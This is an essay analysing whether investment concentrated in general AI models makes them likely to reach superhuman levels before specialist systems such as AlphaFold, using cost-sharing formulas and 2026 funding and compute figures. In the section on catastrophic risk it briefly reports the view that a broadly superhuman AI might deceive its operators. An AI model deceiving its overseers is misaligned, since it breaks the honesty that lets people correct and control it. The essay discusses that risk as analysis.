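# Do Economic Incentives Make General AI Models Likely to Reach Superhuman Levels Before Specialist Systems?

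## What is being compared, and the claims the argument rests on

A general model is a single trained AI model that its maker sells for many unrelated kinds of work. For example, Claude, from the AI company Anthropic, drafts contracts, writes software and answers chemistry questions. A specialist system is an AI system that its maker trains for one field. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, but it cannot draft a contract. Investors seem to be putting far more money into general models than into specialist systems. This may lead general models to outperform the best human experts first, but that conclusion depends on several steps, some of which hold in one field and fail in another.

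The line between general and specialist systems is blurry, as AlphaFold shows. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, class it as narrow because it performs a single task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, counts the later AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because scientists can adapt models of this type to related tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reject the two-way split and propose five levels of generality instead. For economic incentives, the relevant difference is how many markets share the cost of developing a system. AlphaFold 3 serves structural biology and neighbouring fields, while Claude serves law, software, chemistry and new markets as they arise, so AlphaFold counts as a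 specialist here.

### How companies build these systems, and what they pay for

Building a general model starts with pre-training. The developer feeds billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through a neural network (a web of connected units), and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the network makes errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adapts the broad but unrefined model to particular uses. The developer might train it further on a large set of radiology images, or reward it for correct answers in mathematics and programming, where software can check them. This stage needs less computing but a great deal of human labour. Inference is running the finished model, which happens every time a customer makes a request.

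Pre-training and post-training are mostly fixed costs, which the developer pays once however many people use the model. The main marginal cost is inference, the cost of serving one more request. The same survey puts the price of developing a leading general system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of the economic case for general models rests on spreading this cost across many fields. If customers in fifty fields share it equally, each field pays a fiftieth, whereas weather customers alone must pay for training a weather system.

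Newer "reasoning" models raise the marginal cost of a request because they write out long intermediate working before they answer, which uses more computing. But the price of reaching any fixed score on a standard test has fallen rapidly since 2023. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites two estimates of the yearly drop, one of five to ten times and the other of thirteen times.

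Some products are hybrids. For example, a company can train a general model further on radiology scans and sell the result only to hospitals. The extra training is an adaptation cost, the cost of making a general model good at one field. Since most of the money behind the product went into the general model, it makes sense to credit the product to the general side. A company that built its radiology system from scratch would instead pay a stand-alone cost, and its product would count toward the specialist side.

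### Superhuman compared with whom?

Morris and colleagues define superhuman performance as outperforming all humans, and they measure skill only against adults who have the skill in question. A more usable definition for forecasting is that a system is superhuman at a stated task if it does the task better than the best human experts do with their usual tools. Whether the experts have those tools greatly affects which systems qualify.

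If the comparison excludes tools, AI only has to outperform unaided human experts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that computers did this in arithmetic long ago. But accountants use spreadsheets, so adding faster than an unaided accountant gives an AI no advantage over the profession. Morris and colleagues leave open whether people should be allowed tools in the comparison, and suggest the answer may depend on the task. For self-driving cars, they consider the informative comparison to be with a person whose car already has driver-assistance technology.

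The best earlier software can be an even higher bar. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays chess far better than Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever. A general model that learned to beat Carlsen would be superhuman at chess but might still lose every game to Stockfish, a specialist chess engine. A buyer choosing between products cares about the comparison with other software. Someone worried that AI will let people do dangerous things they could not do before has more reason to compare it with experts and their tools.

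Protein structure shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Both Morris and colleagues and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* call AlphaFold superhuman because it predicts structures more accurately than the most capable scientists. That is reasonable, but scientists who need a structure run prediction software or measure the protein in a laboratory rather than guess it from the sequence. AlphaFold's advantage over a scientist with a laboratory is mostly in speed and cost.

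Genewein and colleagues observe that better technology makes people more capable, which raises the standard a superhuman system must meet. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at anything by first building one and then using it. To avoid this problem, they fix the technology and require a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years with the technology of 2010. That is a sensible definition of superintelligence, but it is much too demanding for judging whether a general or specialist system becomes superhuman first in one field. A simpler remedy is to specify the year of the tools people use, since a chemist in 2026 may well be using Claude and is harder to beat than the same chemist in 2020.

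Some human baselines are too low to show that an AI is superhuman. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and the same tools as the AI. That suits a test of human-level ability, but outperforming this sample at drug design would not show that an AI is better than the people who design drugs. *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) also finds that the usual methods for measuring human performance are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support many claims of superhuman results.

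### Three meanings of "first"

If "first" means first in any field, specialist systems have already reached superhuman levels first. Morris and colleagues' 2023 list of superhuman systems includes AlphaFold, Stockfish and the game-playing program AlphaZero, all of them narrow, and no general systems. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that many machines already perform at superhuman levels in narrow domains.

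"First" can also mean first in a given field, in which case the answer can differ from field to field. Specialist systems were first in chess and protein structure. General models have a strong claim to being first in parts of mathematics. Genewein and colleagues credit today's frontier models (the most capable general ones) with feats that include a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups. Many other fields are still open, and arguments about budgets and costs can change a forecast for those fields.

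The third possibility is being the first to reach superhuman levels across many fields at once. A single specialist cannot do this by definition. Genewein and colleagues use "superintelligence" only for systems that are superhuman across virtually all domains, which excludes AlphaFold however good it gets. The only serious rival to a general model here is a team of specialists under common direction, which Goldfeder and colleagues recommend building. Somebody would have to pay for every specialist on the team, so economics is more useful for predicting when this milestone will be reached than which side will reach it.

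Whether general or specialist systems become superhuman first matters for catastrophic risk because they are dangerous in different ways. People using a system that is superhuman only at designing molecules still have to supply the plan, the materials and the intent. Morris and colleagues therefore expect the risks of narrow systems to come mainly from human actions such as misuse. They associate many of the worries about human extinction with the highest level of general AI, where a system that outperforms its operators at a broad range of tasks might deceive them. They add that the order in which a single model gains skills also matters, since strong chemical engineering without strong ethical reasoning could be dangerous.

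Specialist and general systems also differ in how much warning they give. A company builds a specialist deliberately, by picking the field, raising money and hiring people who know it, whereas a general model can pick up a field as a by-product of training on everything else. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

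### The four claims

The economic argument for general models getting there first comes down to four claims.

1. Money concentrates in general models.
2. Money buys capability: more spending makes a system better at the work in question.
3. A general model gains a new field more cheaply than anyone can build a specialist for it.
4. Specialist makers lack the funds or the motive to get there sooner.

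The claim about concentration concerns the economy as a whole, so it needs checking only once. Companies that make general models do spend large sums. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. But sorting money by company can mislead, because some companies build both kinds of system. Google DeepMind, for example, makes Gemini, a general model, and also made AlphaFold, a specialist system.

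The other three claims must all hold in a given field for the argument to give a reason to expect the general model to reach superhuman levels there first.

There is decent evidence that, on average, more spending produces more capable models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a strong correlation between computing and capability, and Genewein and colleagues call scaling laws, the formulas that relate the two, highly predictive over a limited range, with known exceptions. However, the benefit varies by field. More chips help most where software can generate and mark millions of practice problems, as in mathematics. Where each piece of feedback requires a laboratory experiment or a year of waiting, a developer with a hundred times the budget may learn little faster than its rivals, and whoever holds the data has the better chance.

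Money is also only part of what drives progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms 3 times. Together, these multiply effective computing by about 11 each year. Only the growth in spending requires bigger budgets, so a specialist company with a flat budget would still get 4.5 times as much effective computing each year (1.5 × 3), provided it could buy the same chips and learn the same methods. With a hundredth of a frontier lab's budget, it would match the lab's present effective computing in about three years. If concentrating on one field cut the computing it needed by a factor of a hundred, its smaller budget would put it at no disadvantage.

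The claim about cheaper entry depends on whether concentration saves that much, which is disputed. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialists outperform generalists, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every problem, and negative transfer, where training on one task makes a model worse at another because the two compete for the same capacity. In their view, an AI that does both protein folding and laundry will probably be worse at protein folding than a specialist.

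The theorem is weak support for this because it concerns performance across all possible problems, while the fields people pay for are a tiny subset that share much of their structure. Negative transfer is a better objection, because researchers do observe it. But Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a broad system could keep up by sending each task to a specialised part of itself, as they acknowledge existing models do. They also argue from limited resources. They may well be right when budgets are equal, but the economic argument assumes that budgets are very unequal. Comparing the adaptation cost with the stand-alone cost would settle the matter in a given field. If the stand-alone cost is lower, a small company can afford to reach superhuman performance first, which is roughly the situation in chess today.

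The claim about funds and motive is separate, because the cheaper approach may not come first. A drug company that expects billions from a single medicine may build its own system at twice the cost of adapting a general model because no frontier lab has worked on its problem yet. Specialists can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who did this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation alone cannot make a model better than the best available teacher, but it can save a specialist much of the cost of developing general skills, leaving its budget for work in its field.

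The argument would have made the wrong prediction about AlphaFold. When it appeared, no amount of extra training would have made the general models of the time good at predicting protein structure, so their developers could not have entered the field cheaply. AlphaFold's makers also had Google's backing and a strong scientific motive. Two of the field-by-field claims failed, and the specialist came first. A specialist won't necessarily come first in every field where a claim fails, since a general model may still become good at the field as a by-product of work its developer does for other customers.

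## Measuring how much money goes to each kind of system

The four common measures of the money behind an AI company are the capital it has raised, its valuation, its yearly spending, and the amount of computing it uses. They can give very different results. By valuation, Anthropic is about thirty times the size of Isomorphic Labs, the leading company in AI drug discovery. But Anthropic's yearly spending on computing is less than twice what investors put into AI drug discovery in 2026. So the claim that money concentrates in general models needs to specify a measure, preferably one related to capability.

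### What each measure counts

Capital raised is the cash a company gets from investors by selling shares. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 and sold shares to the public for the first time in November. The public offering raised $93.5 billion before fees, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders (Anthropic 2026). Anthropic also sold $26.0 billion of shares privately to seven technology firms, including Google and Nvidia. Together the three sales brought the company $182.6 billion. This total shows roughly how much Anthropic can spend on top of its revenue, but not how fast it will spend the money or on what.

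Capital raised also doesn't include money that other companies borrow for a lab's benefit. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, identified nearly $50 billion of such debt behind Anthropic's computing. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company that buys AI chips and leases them to Anthropic, and another $15.2 billion to the builders of five data centres. Anthropic borrowed none of this money but will bear the cost through lease payments over several years, so adding the debt to its yearly spending would count the same chips twice.

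A valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, gave a valuation of $1.5 trillion for Anthropic at its offering price. A week later, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gave about $1.2 trillion for Anthropic and about $1.25 trillion for OpenAI. The difference between the Anthropic figures may reflect a falling share price or another way of counting shares, but the company had much the same computers on both dates. Valuations depend on the profits that investors expect over many years, and they affect capability only indirectly, by letting a company raise more cash for each share it sells.

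Yearly spending is more informative because the money has bought something, though prices can distort it. Measuring the computing used avoids this distortion. Epoch AI expresses it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed.

Of the four measures, computing used probably bears most directly on capability. The most important part is research compute, the computing used for experiments, data generation and training runs that improve a model, but outsiders can rarely see it separately. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between developing models and serving customers in 2025, so its total was about twice its research compute. Computing is also not the bottleneck in every field. If a developer mostly lacks laboratory results, a dollar spent on experiments may improve its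 system more than a dollar spent on chips, and spending is then the better measure.

### What the general labs spend

The best public accounts of a frontier lab come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly four times the $2.334 billion of a year earlier. The expense for the third quarter alone was higher still, at $9.9 billion, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese news item on the filing. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* converts the third-quarter figure to an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. It finds that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year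 and OpenAI's about threefold.

Some of that growth comes from higher prices. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that $5.0 billion of the third-quarter bill went on short-term contracts, which the company describes as significantly more expensive than its multi-year ones. If the short-term contracts cost 50% more, the quarter's $9.9 billion would have bought as much computing as $8.2 billion at multi-year prices.

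The table below compares Anthropic with its main rivals. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (Epoch AI, 2026) collects the 2024 and 2025 spending figures from press reports of cloud bills. OpenAI's 2026 figure is planned spending, which its president, Greg Brockman, gave in testimony. The last column shows Epoch AI's median estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Lab | Computing bill, 2024 | Computing bill, 2025 | Computing bill, 2026 | Computing used, December 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) |
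|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | about $50 billion (planned) | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) |
| Google DeepMind | – | – | – | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) |
| Anthropic | $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion | $18.8 billion (to September) | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | – | – | – | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) |
| SpaceXAI | – | – | – | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) |

Google DeepMind has no comparable bill because it uses its parent company's computers. Median estimates put its computing power at about nine-tenths of OpenAI's, though the range is wide enough that it may have had more than OpenAI or much less. If DeepMind had rented the median amount on OpenAI's terms, and its computing power had grown at the same pace as OpenAI's, it would have paid about $15 billion in 2025. The real cost was probably lower because Google designs many of its own chips.

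The largest figures in Anthropic's filing are commitments to future spending. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the amendment of 10 November lists $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due from 2031 to 2045. An earlier amendment included a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments outside the stated total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

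The $70.7 billion is fairer to compare with one year of specialist funding than the $900.9 billion, which covers almost two decades. It is already large, at nearly 1.8 times the third quarter's annual rate. The figure may overstate how much computing Anthropic will use, because some of the contracts may oblige the company to pay for capacity it leaves idle.

Anthropic's net loss, also reported in the filing, is a poor measure of its spending. The loss was $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but EconoTimes attributes $72.4 billion of it to changes in the value of financial instruments such as convertible notes, not to money spent on things like chips. The operating loss was $693 million.

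### What investors put into specialists

The largest total for specialists is in drug discovery, where AI companies raised a record $23.2 billion in 2026, up to early December. The figure comes from the funding database Dealroom, cited in the Chinese-language article *OpenAI失速、Anthropic破发，钱却疯狂涌入AI制药* (陈, 2026).

I would be wary of treating that as a precise figure.

 

Other counts are much lower. *All the fundraising deals in the AI in drug discovery market*, from the market research vendor New Market Pitch, lists $3.1 billion across 38 rounds between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Timing explains part of the gap, since some very large rounds came later, but it probably doesn't explain a sevenfold difference. BioPharma Dive (2026) reported that a single $2.1 billion round had inflated the year's venture total for biotechnology as a whole. In March, S&P Global (2026)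 reported that venture funding for all US biotechnology companies had fallen 8% year on year to $13.3 billion. The regions and periods differ, but Dealroom's $23.2 billion for the AI part alone suggests that it includes many companies that mainly develop drugs and use AI in the process.

Even a precise total would overstate what specialists spend on AI, because it would include money for laboratories and trials. Isomorphic Labs (2026) plans to use its latest $5 billion partly for better models and partly for the infrastructure to take its drug candidates into clinical trials. Trials are expensive, and most of the money spent on them does not improve a model, though the results may later serve as training data.

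Partnership deals can inflate the total for specialist systems far more. When a drug company licenses AI technology, the announced value includes payments the company will make only if a drug passes certain milestones. 陈 cites figures showing that AI deals in the first half of 2026 had a total announced value of more than $50 billion but upfront payments of only $1.8 billion. Using the announced value would overstate the upfront cash by a factor of about 28.

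Some of the money counted as specialist funding may go to general systems. Cure's *AI Drug Discovery Funding Tracker 2026* (2026) lists $237 million for Pathos AI, whose platform uses thousands of AI agents to combine clinical and genomic data. If those agents run on a general model, Pathos will pay part of that money to a frontier lab.

Venture totals also err in the other direction, because they miss specialist work inside large firms. The drug company Novartis has built its own data platform and uses AI with it, but that spending doesn't appear in any funding round. AlphaFold never appeared in a venture total either. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind covers basic AI research as well as frontier models, so the computing behind a project like AlphaFold would probably be counted as general spending. Acquisitions make the two kinds of spending even harder to separate. Anthropic paid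 $400 million in shares for Coefficient Bio, an AI drug company with fewer than ten employees, according to 陈.

Comparable totals for chip design and weather forecasting are hard to find because much of that work happens inside chipmakers, established software companies and public weather services, which rarely report their AI budgets separately. The best we can do is calculate how large the missing amounts would have to be to change the answer.

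### One ratio, worked through

Capital raised in 2026 is a reasonable first measure because figures are available for both kinds of system. Anthropic, a single general AI lab, raised $182.6 billion in three share sales between May and November. That is about eight times the $23.2 billion raised by the whole specialist field of AI drug discovery from January to early December. The true gap is wider, because the $182.6 billion leaves out what Anthropic raised earlier in the year.

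If chip design and weather each raised as much as drug discovery, which is probably an overestimate, the specialist total becomes $69.6 billion and the ratio falls to 2.6, with OpenAI and Google still excluded from the general total. The ratio rises to 26 if we compare Anthropic with only the best-funded specialist, Isomorphic, which raised $7.1 billion in 2026. Comparing companies is arguably more relevant, since a field's total funding does its members little good if they spend it duplicating each other's work.

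Computing takes more effort because specialists seldom report how much they use. But we can ask how much their money would buy:

1. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 an hour in 2024 for the equivalent of one H100. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that comes to about $17,100.
2. At that price, $23.2 billion would rent 1.36 million H100-equivalents for a year, which is more than Anthropic was using in December 2025.
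3. Drug companies also have to pay for chemists, laboratories and trials. If a tenth of the money went on computing, they could rent about 136,000 H100-equivalents.
4. The five labs in the table used about 6.1 million between them, or 45 times as much.
5. If half of the labs' computing went on research, as at OpenAI, and the specialists used all of theirs for research, the ratio would be about 23.

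The tenth is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. With a third instead, the last ratio would drop to about 7. On the other hand, the calculation compares the labs' computing at the end of 2025 with money that specialists raised in 2026, and the labs have grown a great deal since.

| Measure | General side | Specialist side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital raised in 2026 | Anthropic, $182.6 billion (from May onwards) | AI drug discovery, $23.2 billion | 8 |
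| Valuation | Anthropic, $1.5 trillion | Isomorphic, about $50 billion | 30 |
| Yearly spending | Anthropic's computing, about $40 billion | AI drug discovery, if it spent all $23.2 billion in a year | 1.7 |
| Computing used | Five labs, 6.1 million H100-equivalents | AI drug discovery, 136,000 (if a tenth of funding buys computing) | 45 |
| Research compute | Half of the above | The same 136,000 | 23 |

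The valuation row is the weakest. The $50 billion for Isomorphic is a Bloomberg figure that 陈 repeats, and MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) notes that the company declined to disclose its valuation. The yearly spending row heavily favours the specialists because it compares their entire funding with one part of Anthropic's costs.

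Only part of the world's spending on data centres goes towards developing general models. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, which would be about 43 times the $23.2 billion for drug discovery. But much of the capacity goes to serving finished models, or to customers unconnected to frontier labs, some of them specialists. A year's capital spending also buys buildings that will be used for years. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, and the cost of running it at $0.9 billion a year.

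General models receive more money than specialist systems on every measure here, by a factor of anywhere from less than 2 to 45. None of these ratios measures how much a general lab spends on any particular field. If Anthropic devoted 1% of that $182.6 billion to drug discovery, it would spend $1.8 billion, far less than the specialists raised. The other 99% would help only to the extent that training on software, law and everything else also makes the model better at finding drugs, an effect called transfer.

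### What the rest of the world's AI computing was doing

Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier labs in the table together probably had less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Chipmakers had by then sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, but some of those chips were still in transit or waiting to be installed. About 16 million were running if chips take one quarter to go into service, or about 12 million if they take two.

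Epoch AI published more detailed estimates for each lab four months later, and their medians add up to 6.1 million. That is 38% of the 16 million, but 51% of the 12 million. The share is therefore probably under half, but this isn't certain.

Whatever the exact share, specialists in science and engineering probably did not use most of the remainder. Epoch AI does not attempt a full breakdown, but the likely users it lists include smaller developers of language models and companies running models that anyone can download, both of which count as general here. The list also includes biology, robotics, and image and audio generation. Google assigns about half of its AI computing to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that use Gemini.

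Recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see on services such as Instagram, are specialist systems with very large budgets. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and outside estimates from the middle of that year put recommenders' share of its computing at about half. At that share, recommenders would account for roughly a million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Anthropic used in total. Venture capital totals exclude this spending because Meta pays for it out of advertising revenue.

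Recommender systems are an exception to the claim that money concentrates in general models. They suggest that a company will fund a specialist system on the scale of a frontier lab if one narrow task earns enough. The exception does not extend to specialist systems for drug discovery or weather unless those fields can earn money in a similar way.

The labs' share is also rising. Epoch AI gives an example where Anthropic and OpenAI start with 20% of the world's AI computing and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. At those rates, they would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. Epoch AI presents this as a naive illustration, and the rates probably wouldn't last that long. In June 2026 it projected that capital spending at five of the largest owners of data centres would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter,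 which limits how quickly they can keep adding capacity.

This would affect specialists through prices, since they rent chips in the same market. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen about 30% in 2026, and said Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause. The earlier estimate assumed that a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing each year, which gives a specialist with a flat budget 4.5 times as much effective computing. If rental prices instead rise 30% a year, and algorithms still become three times as efficient, the same budget yields only about 2.3 times as much. A specialist with a hundredth of a frontier lab's budget would then need between five and six years, rather than three, to match the lab's present effective computing.

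## Working out whether one model can pay for many fields

Using one model for many fields saves money if developing it and adapting it to each field costs less in total than building specialist systems instead.

### The cost test

Let F be the shared cost of developing a general model, and a the adaptation cost for each field. Serving n fields then costs F + na. If a specialist has a stand-alone cost of s, covering the same n fields with specialists costs ns. As long as a is smaller than s, the general model is cheaper overall when

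n > F / (s − a)

Suppose F is $10 billion, a is $0.2 billion and s is $1 billion. Using the general model in a field saves $0.8 billion, so it takes 12.5 fields to recover the $10 billion. At 12 fields, the specialists cost $12.0 billion and the general model costs slightly more, $12.4 billion. At 50 fields, the specialists cost $50 billion and the general model costs $20 billion.

Differences in field size are easy to handle by adding up the saving for every field the model enters and checking whether the total exceeds F. It is harder to meet the requirement that both approaches reach the same standard, in this case superhuman performance. For protein structure, a was effectively infinite when AlphaFold appeared.

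Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, gave an early statement of the economic argument. They divide a general model's costs into a large fixed cost of training, a cost for each fine-tuned version (one trained further for a particular purpose), and a low cost of running it. The first two correspond to F and a. They expect fine-tuning to cost much less than training because it takes less time, data and computing. They are very likely right, but they are comparing a with F. Whether a general model is the cheaper way to enter a field depends on how a compares with s, which they don't estimate.

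They also use "economies of scope" in two senses. In one, a single model serves several industries after minor changes, as when the same model plans holidays and checks code for errors. In the other, a single company makes several models more cheaply than separate companies could. Company-level savings help large labs without necessarily helping general models. Google DeepMind can share chips and engineers between Gemini and AlphaFold even if Gemini learns nothing about proteins. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic spent years building to assign its work to different chips across several cloud providers. The same software could presumably schedule the training of a weather model.

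Vipra and Korinek mention only "some economies of scope" in their summary but expect "very large" ones in the body of the paper, and they don't measure them. They also point out that several labs training similar models duplicate the fixed cost. If five labs each spent $10 billion and entered different fields, they would need 62.5 fields in total to break even, rather than the 12.5 that one lab would need.

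### When other customers have already paid

The break-even number matters to an investor deciding whether to fund a general model from nothing, but much less to a lab that already has one. Once software customers have paid the $10 billion, the lab can enter another field for $0.2 billion while a specialist company still has to spend $1 billion, so the only remaining comparison is between a and s.

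This makes it profitable to use general models in fields that could never have paid for building one. A field worth $0.5 billion would not repay a $1 billion specialist, let alone a $10 billion general model, but it would repay the adaptation cost more than twice over. In fields like this, the general model may well reach superhuman level first because nobody builds a specialist.

But where s is below a, building a specialist is cheaper than adapting the general model, even if the lab has already spent F. If a small team can build a good specialist for $50 million and adapting a general model would cost $200 million, the specialist is $150 million cheaper. Weather prediction is probably one such field, since specialists there have done well on small budgets.

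Entry costs more than it seems to, for two reasons. The first is that labs have to pay F repeatedly, because they keep replacing their models. If F started at $10 billion and grew fourfold a year, the rate in You's figures for Anthropic's computing bill, it would reach $160 billion after two years, and the number of fields needed to break even would rise from 12.5 to 200. There probably aren't 200 fields of that size, so the fields that already bring in money would have to bring in far more.

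The other complication is that the cost *a* should include the value of whatever the lab gives up. If the chips and staff for a chemistry project would otherwise have earned $0.6 billion in software, then entering chemistry costs $0.6 billion, even if the bill is only $0.2 billion. Anthropic was paying extra for short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, which suggests it had little computing to spare.

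### What the shared cost comes to

Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model in 2023, cost more than $100 million. They warn that estimates of computing costs usually cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) shows that such estimates can leave out most of the money spent on computing for R&D.

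Two Chinese developers of general models, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each company's final runs from the number of calculations required, the speed of the chips, how fully the company used the chips, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Companies pay for research some months before they release a model, so Denain and Wu matched each period of spending with models that came out about a quarter later. The OpenAI figures come from earlier work at Epoch AI.

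| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The companies spent the rest on experiments, generating synthetic data, and training models they never released. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably made up a larger share of computation than of spending.

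Whether F covers only the final training run or all the research depends on who is paying. A frontier lab must also pay for failed experiments. A follower can skip some of them by reading the leader's publications or training on its models' outputs. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for such training.

If followers save on experiments, final runs should take a larger share of their research budgets. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Specialists can copy in the same way, which lowers s as well as F.

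Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers, based on press reports that included projections. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that serving customers accounted for less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026. If all the rest went to research, Anthropic spent at least about $6 billion on research compute in six months, or $12 billion at an annual rate.

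With the saving of $0.8 billion per field from the earlier example, these figures give very different break-even numbers:

| What counts as the shared cost | F | Fields needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's final runs, 2024 | $0.48 billion | 0.6 |
| Anthropic's research compute, 2025 | $4.1 billion | 5.1 |
| OpenAI's research compute, 2024 | $5.0 billion | 6.3 |
| Anthropic's research compute plus all staff and other costs, 2025 | $7.0 billion | 8.8 |
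| Anthropic's research compute, first half of 2026 at an annual rate | $12 billion | 15 |

Counting only final runs makes a general model appear to pay for itself in its first field, which is badly wrong for a company at the frontier. The larger figures overstate the shared cost, because they include some research that serves only one field. If a lab generates a million synthetic chemistry problems, the cost belongs in a, but the accounts don't separate it.

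### What a specialist costs

Stand-alone costs are harder to find, but there is a rough figure for Hailuo 02, one of the video-generation models that MiniMax makes alongside its language models. Denain and Wu estimate that its final training run cost about $18 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million. If that run accounted for 22.6% of the research spending on the model, as final runs did across the company, the full cost was about $80 million.

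That is far below $1 billion. If every specialist cost $80 million, a general model with a shared cost of $5 billion would need more than 62 fields to break even, and that assumes adapting it is free. Nobody would build a frontier model to serve a collection of small fields like that, so a few very large markets have to pay for it first.

In drug discovery, both costs may be much higher than in the example. Isomorphic Labs raised $5 billion in its latest funding round alone, although some of that will pay for clinical trials. If Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio to make Claude better at drug discovery, that purchase alone cost $400 million, twice what the example allows for the whole job of adapting the general model.

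### Who is paying now

Anthropic's customers now come close to paying for its research. Parekh calculates that the company spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, but 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. In that later quarter, it had revenue of $11.6 billion and an operating profit of $974 million, so sales covered all its research. This spending then rose to 58 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, and the company returned to an operating loss.

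Smaller developers are far from this point. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax's research compute cost 2.7 times its revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai's cost 6.8 times its revenue in the first half of that year. Anthropic's ratio for 2025 was about 0.9. Investors are paying most of the shared cost at the two Chinese companies and will presumably want a return.

Parekh credits Anthropic's growth to two products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, which sell to programmers and businesses. Selling more to the same kinds of customer is an economy of scale, not of scope. The accounts therefore support the claim that a few large markets can cover nearly all of F, but Anthropic's falling ratio does not prove that one model can cover its costs across many fields.

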